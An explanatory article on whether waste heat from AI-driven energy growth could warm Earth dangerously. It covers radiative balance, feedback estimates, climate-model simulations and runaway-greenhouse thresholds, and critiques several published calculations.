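# Planetary heating from the waste heat of AI computing and industry

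## How waste heat warms a planet, and why AI is part of the question

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as waste heat. Extra heat warms a planet until it radiates that heat away to space. High enough energy use would therefore make Earth's surface unlivable through waste heat alone, without any warming from greenhouse gases. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argue that an AI-run economy could grow to that level. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe boiling oceans in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate that if world energy demand grew by 15% a year, as AI's electricity demand has recently done, waste heat would bring the surface to 100 °C in 67 years.

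Concern about waste heat is much older than AI. Luke Howard's *The Climate of London* (1833) was the first work to document that cities are warmer than the surrounding countryside, and Howard suspected that heat from London's fires, factories and inhabitants was a cause. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (Li, Varquez and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from Howard to a landmark 1971 report on human influence on climate, which described this heat as a possible global disturbance with uncertain effects. Around the same time, the climatologist Mikhail Budyko and the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner warned that growing energy use could overheat the planet.

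### The path of a joule

The joule is a unit of energy. The watt is a unit of power, the rate at which energy flows, and equals one joule per second. A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts.

An ordinary coal-fired power station burns about three joules of coal to generate one joule of electricity for an AI chip. The other two joules escape as heat through the chimney or cooling towers. Fossil fuels typically lose roughly two-thirds of their energy during combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. The joule of electricity warms the power lines a little on its way to the chip. There it pushes electric charge on and off tiny switches, and electrical resistance turns it into heat. The computed answer carries away practically none of the energy.

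Data-centre operators then have to get the heat out of the building. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects that by 2027 a single rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Cooling such a rack means removing as much heat as 30 gas boilers give off. Liquid or air carries this heat outside. If a cooling tower evaporates water, the vapour carries some of the heat and releases it when it condenses into cloud. The warmed air and ground emit infrared radiation, which gases in the air absorb and re-emit many times before the energy escapes to space.

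Nearly all the energy that computing and industry use becomes heat on Earth. The small exceptions include the energy that a smelter stores in aluminium and the energy that a radio mast sends directly to space.

Engineers often use "waste heat" more narrowly, to mean the part of the energy that does no useful work. In that sense, the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) describes two-thirds of global energy supply as wasted. The distinction doesn't matter for the climate, because the useful third also turns into heat, a moment or a few years later. A more efficient chip does more computing per joule without reducing the heat that each joule adds to the air.

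### How a planet stays in balance

Heat flux is power per unit of surface area, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). At Earth's distance, sunlight delivers about 1,360 W/m² to a surface facing the Sun. Earth reflects 30% of the sunlight it receives and absorbs the rest. Its surface area is four times that of the disc over which it intercepts sunlight, so the absorbed flux averaged over the whole surface is 1,360 × 0.7 ÷ 4, or about 240 W/m². The astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam use these values in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), a study of how growing energy use would affect an Earth-like planet.

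In a steady climate the planet sends the same 240 W/m² back to space as infrared, which physicists call radiative balance. When more heat comes in than goes out, the planet warms. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* describes the difference as Earth's energy imbalance. Warmer things radiate more, so the outflow rises until it matches the inflow again at a higher temperature. How much the temperature rises depends on climate feedbacks, which are changes, such as more water vapour in the air, that warming causes and that then add to it or reduce it.

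An early calculation of London's waste heat overestimated the warming because it ignored how heat leaves the city. In 1878 a writer named Eaton worked out from London's coal consumption that the city released about 12 W/m², in modern units, over some 306 square kilometres. He reckoned that this would warm the air by about 1.2 °C an hour. As Li and colleagues point out, a day or slightly more at that rate would have left London over 30 °C hotter than the countryside, which did not happen. Warm city air rises, mixes and blows away, and the hotter it gets, the faster it loses heat. These air movements only carry heat elsewhere on Earth, and the planet as a whole can lose it to space only as infrared radiation.

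The source of the energy also matters, because waste heat disturbs the planet's energy balance only if the climate would not otherwise have received it. Coal, gas, uranium and fusion fuel release energy that would not otherwise have reached the climate, at least on any human timescale. Power beamed down from satellites would also add new heat. A solar panel in a desert mostly diverts sunlight that would have warmed the desert anyway, and a wind turbine uses motion that would have turned into heat. These sources can still have side effects on the balance, such as when a dark panel absorbs more light than pale sand would.

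### Today's energy use beside the other flows

World energy supply grew 1.7% in 2025 and passed 600 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), according to the Energy Institute. That is an average of about 19 terawatts (TW). Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in the same year, according to the IEA, or an average of 0.055 TW. This figure includes data centres that have nothing to do with AI. It leaves out the heat lost at power stations, which could double or triple it where the electricity comes from fossil fuel.

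Radiative forcing, measured in watts per square metre, is the change that some cause makes to the planet's energy balance before the planet has warmed in response. Indicators of Global Climate Change (IGCC), a yearly update by dozens of scientists, puts the forcing from all human causes at about 3.1 W/m² in 2025, 14% more than in 2019. Many comparisons with waste heat still use the 2019 figure of about 2.7 W/m². Greenhouse gases are the main cause of the forcing, and the cooling effect of polluting particles offsets part of their warming.

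| Quantity | Total power | Average over Earth's surface |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre electricity, 2025 | 0.055 TW | 0.0001 W/m² |
| World energy use, 2025 | about 20 TW | 0.04 W/m² |
| Human-caused climate forcing, 2025 | about 1,600 TW | 3.1 W/m² |
| Absorbed sunlight | about 120,000 TW | 240 W/m² |

Waste heat is negligible on a global scale today. Human-caused forcing is about 80 times larger, and absorbed sunlight is about 6,000 times larger. Data centres use roughly 1/350 of humanity's energy, and their electricity use would have to grow nearly 30,000-fold to heat the planet as strongly as human-caused forcing does now.

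Global averages hide local extremes. Li and colleagues report that heat from human activity ranges from a few W/m² in suburbs to several hundred in dense city centres, where it can rival the heat from sunlight. But cities cover little of the planet, so we can learn almost nothing about the global balance from one hot district.

### Why waste heat differs from greenhouse warming

Burning coal warms Earth in two ways. The fire releases heat once, and the carbon dioxide it produces then keeps some infrared radiation from escaping to space for as long as the gas stays in the air. Xiaochun Zhang and Ken Caldeira found in *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing* that the carbon dioxide traps more heat within two months than the fire released. Over the gas's long life in the atmosphere, it traps more than 100,000 times as much.

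A power station that runs continuously releases heat at a steady rate, while its carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere. Caldeira told Scientific American, in *Burning Coal Is Hot, the Global Warming Produced Is Even Hotter*, that after three to five months, depending on the type of station, the accumulated gas heats Earth more than the boiler fires do.

Waste heat does not accumulate the way carbon dioxide does. If every machine stopped tomorrow, the warmth added by their waste heat would escape to space, but the carbon dioxide would remain. This makes waste heat the easier problem to reverse, provided that someone is able and willing to switch the machines off. But clean energy does not solve it. A world that ran entirely on nuclear fusion would emit no carbon dioxide from its power stations but would still release every joule as new heat.

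Confusing waste heat with greenhouse warming produces alarming numbers. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) describe Earth's present energy imbalance of 1.36 W/m², or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, as "un-emitted waste heat". They calculate that a further 0.3 °C of warming, which would bring the world to 1.5 °C, takes 1.42 × 10²³ joules. Dividing that total by the yearly imbalance gives the paper's countdown of 6.5 years to ecological collapse.

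The division is correct, but the equation wrongly treats the imbalance as human waste heat. All the energy humanity used in 2025 came to about 6 × 10²⁰ joules, less than 3% of the imbalance, and the electricity used by data centres came to less than 0.01%. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main driver and that AI's heat is a minor factor for now, but their equation omits the greenhouse effect, the main cause of the imbalance. Their countdown therefore concerns greenhouse warming and would be almost the same without computers.

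### Why AI enters into it

Waste heat would matter, if at all, only after energy use had grown by a factor of hundreds or more. At 2025's growth rate of 1.7% a year, world energy supply would double in about 41 years and take more than 270 years to grow a hundredfold. Few people plan that far ahead, and society would have centuries to change course.

AI might make waste heat a problem sooner. Industry has always been held back by how slowly the human workforce grows. If AI systems and robots could do nearly all work, including building power stations, chip factories and more robots, the workforce could grow as fast as factories could produce it, and each round of growth would help pay for the next. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against such a take-off, judges that the laws of physics must eventually stop it but are "very unlikely" to block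 explosive growth this century, because the economy is still so far from the relevant limits. If that judgement is right, the economy also has room to grow enough for its waste heat to warm the planet.

Current energy forecasts show nothing like this. Electricity use at AI-focused sites jumped by 50% in 2025, but the IEA still projects that data centres will use only 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 0.11 TW. It estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1–4% in 2035, partly because it expects the gains to be mostly in office-type services, which need little energy. The estimate is based on AI making people more productive task by task, so it is good evidence about the next decade of an ordinary economy but has little bearing on one in which machines build machines without human workers. The whole danger depends on the assumption that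 such an economy will exist.

### Three outcomes that people run together

"Boiling the oceans" has become a loose name for several different disasters, which need very different amounts of heat.

Lethal heat stress comes first. People keep cool by sweating, which works only while the surrounding air can take up more moisture. The relevant measure is the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature a surface can reach through evaporation in given air. Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* sets its threshold for heat stress at 12 °C of global warming, nearly nine times the 1.37 °C that the IGCC attributes to human activity so far. The seas would look much as they do now at that level of warming, but the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that most people would live in places where heat can exceed the theoretical limit of survival.

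A runaway greenhouse occurs when warming can no longer restore a planet's heat balance. As a planet warms, its air holds more water vapour, which blocks more infrared. In a thick, moist atmosphere, the infrared that reaches space eventually stops rising with the surface temperature. If the incoming heat exceeds that limit, the planet keeps warming until its oceans have evaporated. A milder state, the moist greenhouse, can set in at an average surface temperature of about 330 K (57 °C), according to the threshold that Balbi and Lingam use. The upper atmosphere is then wet enough for the planet to lose its water slowly to space, but the surface temperature can still hold steady.

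Even in a runaway greenhouse, most of the ocean would evaporate from the surface without boiling. Water boils when the pressure of its vapour equals the pressure on the liquid, which happens at 100 °C at sea level today. But as an ocean heats up, it adds steam to the air, and the weight of that steam raises the pressure and so the boiling point.

Nachtrieb and Smith conflate these outcomes. Their 67 years end at the "Kelvin Limit", a surface temperature of 373 K (100 °C), which they describe as the point at which Earth becomes physically uninhabitable. David Rosenthal objects in his blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before then, so 67 years is an upper bound under their own assumptions. He is right about the order of events, and 12 °C of warming is a far more useful threshold than a 100 °C surface for judging whether waste heat could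 kill people. It also takes much less power to reach.

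## How many terawatts would produce how much warming

Global warming of 12 °C would take between 7,000 and 21,500 TW of waste heat, or about 350 to 1,100 times as much power as humanity uses now. The higher figure comes from a simple formula in which the greenhouse effect stays as strong as it is today while the planet warms. The lower figure comes from a similarly simple formula that includes climate feedbacks. Because these feedbacks are real, the lower figure is a much better estimate, and the true value may be even lower.

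Both formulas give the temperature at which the climate settles if the heat keeps flowing. The oceans warm slowly, so the surface would reach that temperature only after a delay.

### The formula without feedbacks

Balbi and Lingam use a zero-dimensional model, in which the whole planet has a single temperature and there are no continents, seasons or winds. Their formula has five symbols:

- S is the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun, about 1,360 W/m².
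- A is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight that the planet reflects, which is 0.3 for Earth.
- Q is the waste heat per square metre of Earth's surface. It includes only new heat, so an economy that ran on solar power could use more terawatts for the same Q.
- T₀ is the average surface temperature before anyone adds waste heat, about 288 K (15 °C). Temperatures in this formula have to be in kelvins, which start at absolute zero.
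- ΔT is the warming that the waste heat causes.

Without waste heat, the planet absorbs (1 − A)S/4, or 238 W/m², of sunlight and sends the same amount back to space as infrared. The Stefan–Boltzmann law says that a surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴, where σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m² per K⁴. At 288 K this comes to 390 W/m². Only about 61% of that amount leaves the planet, and the greenhouse effect accounts for the difference. If ε stands for this fraction, the balance is:

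(1 − A)S/4 = εσT₀⁴

Waste heat adds Q to the incoming side. The surface then has to warm by ΔT before the outgoing side catches up:

(1 − A)S/4 + Q = εσ(T₀ + ΔT)⁴

Dividing the second equation by the first removes both σ and ε, provided that ε has not changed:

1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S) = (1 + ΔT/T₀)⁴

Taking the fourth root of both sides and subtracting 1 gives the formula:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

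The term 4Q/((1 − A)S) is the waste heat divided by the absorbed sunlight. If waste heat equals 10% of absorbed sunlight, the absolute temperature rises by a factor of the fourth root of 1.1, which is 1.024. That is an increase of 2.4%, or about 7 °C. The planet is fairly resistant to heating because the power it radiates grows with the fourth power of its temperature, so a 2.4% rise in temperature is enough to radiate 10% more heat.

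To find the power needed for a given warming, the formula can run in reverse:

Q = ((1 − A)S/4) × ((1 + ΔT/T₀)⁴ − 1)

Warming of 12 °C would raise the temperature from 288 K to 300 K, a ratio of 1.0417. The fourth power of that ratio is 1.177, so the waste heat must equal 17.7% of the 238 W/m² of absorbed sunlight, or about 42 W/m². Earth's surface area is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each W/m² corresponds to 510 TW, and the total is about 21,500 TW.

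When Q is small compared with absorbed sunlight, a simpler version is accurate enough. The fourth root of 1 + x is close to 1 + x/4 for small x, which turns the formula into a straight line:

ΔT ≈ T₀Q/((1 − A)S)

For Earth, each W/m² of waste heat causes about 0.3 °C of warming. Today's 20 TW of waste heat, or 0.04 W/m², would therefore warm the planet by about 0.012 °C. At 12 °C of warming, this linear approximation understates the power needed by only about 6%.

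### Adding climate feedbacks

The formula above is only as good as the assumption that ε stays the same. In reality, warming changes how much infrared escapes and how much sunlight the planet reflects. Climate scientists combine these changes in one number, the feedback parameter, written here as λ. It is the extra energy, in W/m², that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming after the feedbacks have acted. Warming stops when the extra loss, λ × ΔT, equals the added heat, so:

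ΔT = Q/λ

The smaller λ is, the more the planet has to warm to get rid of the same heat. The latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, estimates λ in the chapter *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo et al., 2021). The chapter arrives at 1.16 W/m² per °C by adding up the separate processes. In the table below, a positive number means that the planet loses more energy as it warms. The IPCC uses the opposite sign.

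| Process | Change in energy loss per °C of warming (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| Warmer surface and air radiate more | +3.22 |
| More water vapour, and a change in how air cools with height | −1.30 |
| Changes in clouds | −0.42 |
| Less snow and ice | −0.35 |
| Changes in vegetation, dust and gases other than carbon dioxide | +0.01 |
| **Total (λ)** | **+1.16** |

The first row, the Planck response, is nearly the same as the formula without feedbacks. In that formula, each degree of warming increases the energy loss by about 3.3 W/m², close to the 3.22 W/m² that Forster and colleagues get from detailed climate models.

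Water vapour cancels the largest part of this loss. But in a warmer, moister climate, the air high up warms more than the air near the ground, particularly in the tropics, and radiates some of the extra heat to space, which partly offsets the effect of the water vapour. The table gives the combined result.

Melting snow and ice uncover darker land and water, which absorb more sunlight. As the climate warms, low clouds over the subtropical oceans reflect less sunlight, and high clouds rise to colder heights, where they emit less infrared to space.

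Together, the feedbacks cancel 2.06 of the 3.22 W/m² that each degree of warming would otherwise remove, leaving 1.16. The planet therefore has to warm about 2.8 times as much (3.22 ÷ 1.16) to shed the same heat. By this formula, today's waste heat would warm the planet by about 0.03 °C.

The following table shows the power needed for three levels of warming. The multiples compare it with today's use of about 20 TW.

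| Warming | Without feedbacks | With feedbacks (λ = 1.16) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 10 W/m²; 5,100 TW; 260 times today's use | 3.5 W/m²; 1,800 TW; 90 times |
| 6 °C | 20 W/m²; 10,400 TW; 520 times | 7.0 W/m²; 3,600 TW; 180 times |
| 12 °C | 42 W/m²; 21,500 TW; 1,100 times | 14 W/m²; 7,100 TW; 350 times |

A handy rule follows from the right-hand column: about 600 TW of new heat warms the planet by 1 °C.

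### How firm the 7,100 TW figure is

Forster and colleagues call it "virtually certain" that the feedbacks taken together amplify the Planck response. The 21,500 TW figure is therefore best read as a ceiling on the heat needed for 12 °C of warming, calculated for a planet more stable than Earth.

The strength of the feedbacks is less certain. The chapter gives a 90% range for λ of 0.51 to 1.81 W/m² per °C. Across that range, 12 °C of warming would take between 3,100 and 11,100 TW of waste heat, and 7,100 TW might warm the planet by about 8 to 27 °C.

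Clouds cause most of this uncertainty. Their effect could be more than twice the central estimate, or it could slightly reduce warming, though the chapter describes this as very unlikely. Even if every other row of the feedback table were exactly right, the range for clouds alone would put the power needed for 12 °C of warming between 3,900 and 10,300 TW.

The warming that carbon dioxide causes provides a check on the central value. The chapter estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds 3.93 W/m² of forcing and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. The warming estimate draws on measured temperatures and ancient climates as well as studies of individual feedbacks. Dividing 3.93 by 3 gives a λ of about 1.3, at which 12 °C of warming would take 8,000 TW. The two methods differ by little more than a tenth, much less than the uncertainty in either.

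All of this evidence concerns warming that had other causes. It still gives a reasonable first estimate for waste heat, because water vapour, snow and ice respond to the temperature around them whether the heat came from a reactor or from carbon dioxide. The match may not be exact, because carbon dioxide and waste heat also have different direct effects. Carbon dioxide alters clouds and plant growth before the surface has warmed, and scientists count those changes as part of its forcing. Waste heat enters mostly near the ground, where it can change how air rises and clouds form. The climate scientist Mark Flanner added waste heat to a global climate model to test the climate's response.

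### What the simple formulas leave out

The largest omission in a 12 °C calculation is the change in feedbacks as the planet warms. Most of the evidence for λ = 1.16 applies to warming of a few degrees. Forster and colleagues have high confidence that λ gets smaller at higher temperatures, so each further W/m² causes more warming than the one before. Water vapour is the main reason in most models, followed by clouds. The feedback from snow and ice weakens, because a hot planet has little of either left to melt, but this offsets only part of the change.

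In a comparison of ten models cited in the chapter, seven became more sensitive as they warmed, though some other modelling studies found the opposite. Evidence from the early Eocene, roughly 50 million years ago, supports the seven. Earth was much hotter then, and each unit of forcing seems to have caused more warming than it does today. But estimates of how quickly λ falls vary so much that the chapter gives no figure for it. As an illustration, if λ averaged 0.8 over the first 12 °C of warming, about 4,900 TW would be enough to produce that warming.

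Some theoretical and modelling studies also suggest that feedbacks could strengthen sharply over a narrow range of temperatures, and that the change might be hard to reverse. Forster and colleagues have low confidence that this happens at all. Including such a jump in an estimate of lethal power would be a mistake, but a formula with a constant λ could not predict one.

The value of λ also excludes some slow or indirect effects. The chapter calculates it for a fixed amount of carbon dioxide, so it leaves out any carbon that warming releases from soils and oceans. It also leaves out the ice sheets, which take thousands of years to adjust and whose loss would very likely add to the warming over that time. Antarctica could eventually lose all its ice at 7–13 °C of warming, a range that includes the benchmark. This would matter only if waste heat continued for millennia, and people would face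 the lethal heat long before then.

The table of power against warming treats waste heat as the only cause, but greenhouse gases would add to the warming. If today's human-caused forcing of 3.1 W/m² persisted, it would supply more than a fifth of the 14 W/m² needed for 12 °C above the pre-industrial climate. Waste heat would then have to supply only 10.8 W/m², or about 5,500 TW. If the world kept burning fossil fuel while its energy use grew rapidly, even less waste heat would be needed to reach 12 °C.

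Land generally warms more than the ocean, and the Arctic more than either, so a global average warming of 12 °C would probably mean more than 12 °C in most of the places where people live. The machines would also be unevenly spread. If all 7,100 TW were released on land, the average there would be about 48 W/m², several times what a typical suburb gives off today, and industrial regions would release far more. Winds would carry much of the heat away, but the people nearest the machines would still experience local warming on top of the global warming.

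λ also depends on where the heat ends up. Low clouds respond differently to warming in different parts of the ocean, so two worlds with the same average temperature can lose different amounts of energy to space. Forster and colleagues expect the pattern of greenhouse warming to shift over the coming decades in a way that strengthens the feedbacks, mostly through clouds. That projection can't be used to predict how clouds would respond to giant industrial zones, which would heat the planet in a different pattern.

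Accounting for most of these omissions would probably increase the estimated warming for a given amount of heat. The uneven pattern and the direct effects on clouds could raise or lower it. Warming of 12 °C would probably take several thousand terawatts. A reasonable central estimate is 7,100 TW, but the true figure could be further below that than the formula suggests.

### Why leaving out the greenhouse effect matters

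A rough estimate that circulates in online discussions of boiling oceans shows how easily the simple approach can mislead. It multiplies the 19 TW that humanity used in 2023 by a thousand and treats Earth as a bare sphere with no greenhouse effect, which would have an average temperature of 254 K (−19 °C). Adding 19,000 TW, or 37 W/m², raises that to 264 K, a warming of about 10 °C. The person who posted the estimate acknowledges that it ignores the greenhouse effect and expects that water vapour, carbon dioxide and methane would increase the warming.

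Leaving out the greenhouse effect causes two errors. The small one is that the starting temperature is more than 30 °C too low. Correcting it to 288 K while keeping the greenhouse effect fixed raises the calculated warming only from 10 °C to about 11 °C, because the fourth-root formula gives nearly the same percentage increase from either starting temperature.

The large error comes from leaving out the feedbacks. With λ = 1.16, the same 37 W/m² would produce 32 °C of warming. This figure is not a forecast, because it would bring the average surface temperature to about 47 °C, and the modelling evidence that Forster and colleagues reviewed on changing feedbacks extends only to about 40 °C. But there is little reason to expect the true answer to be near 10 °C. That much warming would take only about 5,900 TW, some 300 times today's energy use, and so would come well before a thousandfold increase.

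Nachtrieb and Smith use the same bare-sphere equation for their much hotter "Kelvin Limit". They start from about 255 K, the temperature at which a sphere with no atmosphere would emit as much infrared as Earth absorbs in sunlight. But they call the end point of 373 K, the boiling point of water at sea level, a surface temperature. Their Earth therefore has to warm by 118 °C, while the real surface, at 288 K, would have to warm by only 85 °C. Their calculation gives a required power of about 430,000 TW. Starting from 288 K, with the greenhouse effect still fixed, lowers this to about 220,000 TW.

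Halving the power shortens the paper's countdown only from 67 years to about 62, because energy use growing at 15% a year doubles in less than five years. The paper explicitly leaves climate change out of its scope, and a few years either way hardly matter for a rough argument about exponential growth. The omission is much more serious if 430,000 TW is taken as the amount of heat Earth could bear before its surface reached 100 °C. At such temperatures the air would be thick with water vapour, and the infrared escaping to space would reach the outgoing-radiation limit long before it could balance that much added heat.

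## What climate models show when heat is added

In three-dimensional climate models, an Earth-like planet can no longer keep its oceans once added heat reaches somewhere between about 12,000 TW and more than 25,000 TW, roughly two to four times the 7,100 TW that would warm the globe by 12 °C. The models heat the planet with a brighter Sun, so these figures are converted from the extra sunlight. A few modellers have simulated waste heat itself, but at much lower power.

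### Simulations of waste heat

Flanner (2009), in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, estimated how much heat people release in each part of the world and added it to a climate model. He distributed each country's heat by population density. Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) explain in slides of the same title that they added all of the heat to the lowest layer of the model's atmosphere, with rough daily and yearly cycles. The heat released in 2005 totaled 14 TW. It averaged 0.028 W/m² over the globe, 0.39 W/m² over the continental United States and 0.68 W/m² over western Europe.

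Flanner ran the model to equilibrium with waste heat at its 2005 level and at the levels projected for 2040 (0.06 W/m²) and 2100 (0.19 W/m², or about 100 TW). Only the 2100 level produced statistically significant warming over whole continents, of 0.4–0.9 °C. The 2005 level did significantly raise the model's yearly average temperature where the heat locally exceeded 3 W/m².

Balbi and Lingam use these results in *Waste Heat and Habitability* to check their fourth-power formula. For the United States and western Europe in 2100, they enter a flux of 1.2 W/m² and get 0.36 °C of warming, against 0.44–0.54 °C in Flanner's simulations. They call this good agreement, but the test is weak because the formula assumes the whole planet receives 1.2 W/m². In Flanner's simulations, the global average was 0.19 W/m², and winds carried heat out of the industrial regions. For 0.19 W/m², the formula gives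 a global warming of about 0.06 °C, which cannot be checked against regional temperatures.

In his master's thesis, *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions*, Steiglechner (2018) calculated the global average warming from waste heat. He used CLIMBER-3α, a model with a detailed ocean, moving sea ice and a simplified atmosphere, and added the heat at the land surface. The 17 TW that people released in 2010 warmed the model by 0.016 °C. In another run, the heat grew by 2% a year until it reached 0.36 W/m² (about 180 TW) in 2130, then stayed constant. After another 120 years, the warming had nearly levelled off at 0.19 °C. In a conference abstract with the same title, Steiglechner, Martin and Feulner (2019) report that simpler models gave similar results, with 0.010–0.016 °C of warming for today's heat and another 0.1–0.2 °C if it grew tenfold.

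CLIMBER-3α warmed by about 0.52 °C per W/m² of added heat. The formula without feedbacks gives 0.3 °C, and λ = 1.16 gives 0.86 °C. If warming stayed proportional to the heat added, the model's result implies that 12 °C of warming would require about 11,700 TW. That estimate is probably too high, because the model was still warming slightly when the run ended and feedbacks strengthen in hotter climates.

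In the thesis, Steiglechner also compares how effectively waste heat and carbon dioxide warm the planet. The model warmed by 0.41–0.47 °C per W/m² while the waste heat was still growing. For steadily rising carbon dioxide, he derives a figure of about 0.48 °C per W/m² from the IPCC's 2013 assessment. The match is not exact, and the IPCC value has an uncertainty of 0.19 °C either way, but the comparison supports applying feedback estimates from greenhouse warming to waste heat.

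Steiglechner tested whether location matters by releasing all the world's waste heat from a single cell of the model's grid. In each case, the heat averaged over the globe reached 0.201 W/m² in 2100.

| Where the heat entered | Warming by 2100 (°C) | Extra sunlight absorbed, mainly as ice melted (W/m²) | Extra heat taken up by the ocean (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.096 | 0.137 | 0.091 |
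| Europe | 0.095 | 0.116 | 0.074 |
| United States | 0.089 | 0.107 | 0.083 |
| North-east China | 0.078 | 0.088 | 0.076 |
| Australia | 0.077 | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Actual distribution | 0.086 | 0.107 | 0.076 |

Moving the heat changed the warming by up to a quarter. Heat released closer to the Arctic melted more ice and snow, which added to the warming. Heat released in Australia melted a good deal of Antarctic sea ice, but the Southern Ocean also soaked up more of it, which held back the warming. A map on Steiglechner, Martin and Feulner's poster *Nuclear power to tackle climate change?* (2019) shows strong warming in the Arctic, where hardly any of the heat was released. (The text of the thesis at one point gives the warming by 2100 as 0.86 °C. This looks like a misprint, since its own map and table show 0.086 °C.)

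Two other groups found much larger regional effects. In *Energy consumption and the unexplained winter warming*, Zhang, Cai and Hu (2013) argue that the 15.8 TW people used in 2006 could disturb the normal circulation of the atmosphere. In their simulations, parts of the United States, Canada and China warmed by as much as 0.5–0.8 degrees in winter while western Europe cooled, according to Science News' *Human-made waste heat warms climate*. The largest warming occurred away from where people used the energy. In *Anthropogenic heat release*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2014) report warming of 1–2 °C at high latitudes in Eurasia and North America.

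These results cannot be signs of large global warming, because 15.8 TW is only 0.03 W/m² when averaged over Earth's surface. A shift in the jet stream can warm one region while it cools another. Such a shift is also hard to separate from the random weather that every climate model generates. Flanner and colleagues noted that finding out when and where waste heat matters most would take a large ensemble, meaning many runs of the same experiment. Since Flanner found no significant continental warming from present-day heat, the large regional figures need confirmation from other models.

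The University of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute describes a study that puts direct heat at about 3% of the current rate of warming, based on Earth's energy imbalance. That figure probably overstates direct heat's share, because the imbalance is only the part of human-caused forcing that warming has not yet offset.

Steiglechner's longest run continued the growth until 2250, when the heat reached about 4 W/m², or 2,000 TW, which is less than a third of 7,100 TW. He used it to study currents in the Atlantic, and he warns that the model cannot reproduce abrupt changes well because it holds features such as glaciers fixed. Evidence about hotter climates comes mostly from planetary scientists, who brighten the Sun in their models to find out when a planet would lose its oceans.

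### Why infrared output levels off

Most infrared radiation escapes to space from high up, where the air above is thin enough to let it through. The temperature at that height determines how much the planet radiates. Today, when the surface warms, the air higher up warms too, so the planet radiates more heat.

In a hot, moist atmosphere, this stops working:

1. The vapour becomes thick enough to block infrared at every wavelength, including those at which heat now escapes directly from the surface.
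2. Infrared can then escape only from the height where the vapour overhead has thinned to a certain amount.
3. If the air is nearly all vapour, the weight of the vapour overhead sets the pressure. The pressure at the emitting height is therefore always the same.
4. In saturated air, which holds as much vapour as it can, each vapour pressure goes with one temperature. The emitting height therefore always has the same temperature and radiates the same amount of heat.

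The Simpson–Nakajima limit is the maximum outgoing infrared radiation for a planet with saturated air. At this limit, a hotter surface evaporates more water and raises the height from which infrared escapes, but the planet sends no more infrared to space. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), a study of planets heated from within, puts published estimates of the limit for an Earth-mass planet at 280–310 W/m². Colin Goldblatt and colleagues calculated 282 W/m² in 2013.

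Waste heat pushes a planet towards this limit more directly than carbon dioxide does. In *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012), Goldblatt and Watson explain that extra carbon dioxide makes the surface warmer while the planet sends the same amount of infrared to space. They conclude that greenhouse gas emissions are unlikely to cause a runaway. Waste heat increases the amount of infrared the planet has to send out, so enough waste heat must push that amount above any fixed limit.

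Earth absorbs about 240 W/m² of sunlight, so a limit of 282 W/m² seems to leave room for 42 W/m² of waste heat, or about 21,000 TW. The fourth-power formula has no such limit. For 42 W/m² it predicts 12 °C of warming and a stable average temperature of 27 °C, because it assumes that a constant fraction of the surface's infrared escapes. In the saturated atmosphere, that fraction falls so quickly as the surface warms that the total escaping stops rising. The formula with λ = 1.16 gives a more realistic prediction of about 36 °C of warming. But it also gives a stable temperature for any amount of heat, whereas beyond the real limit no stable climate exists until the oceans have evaporated.

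Even 21,000 TW is too high an estimate for saturated air, because a warmer Earth would absorb more than 240 W/m² of sunlight. It would have less ice, and the added vapour would absorb sunlight that would otherwise be reflected to space. The extra absorbed sunlight would fill part of the 42 W/m² gap, leaving less for waste heat to supply.

*Validation of Habitable Zone Limits with a New Radiative-Convective Equilibrium Climate Model* (2026) gives an idea of how large that part is. Its one-dimensional model, ExoColumn, represents the whole planet as a single column of air. The column reaches the limit when sunlight is 7.1% stronger than today, which at today's reflectivity adds only 17 W/m² of absorbed sunlight. The average surface temperature is then about 325 K (52 °C). The vapour in the air is equivalent to a layer of water about 1.4 metres deep over the whole planet, so nearly all of the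 ocean is still liquid when the runaway begins.

### How much heat would start a runaway

A threshold for sunlight can be converted into an equivalent amount of waste heat. The extra sunlight is the threshold minus today's global average of about 340 W/m², both measured before reflection. The planet absorbs 70% of that extra sunlight at today's reflectivity, or about 80% in a hot climate that reflects less. Each extra W/m² absorbed across the globe equals 510 TW of waste heat.

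In 1993 James Kasting, Daniel Whitmire and Ray Reynolds used a one-dimensional model to estimate that a runaway greenhouse would begin at 1.41 times present sunlight, equivalent to at least 50,000 TW of added heat. Later one-dimensional models use better data on how water vapour absorbs light, and they reach the threshold with much less added sunlight. *Abrupt climate transition of icy worlds* (2018) gives a threshold of about 1.05 times present sunlight for an Earth-like atmosphere, with an uncertainty of 10%. Three other one-dimensional models, ExoColumn, a variant of ExoColumn, and Clima, give 1.06 to 1.07.

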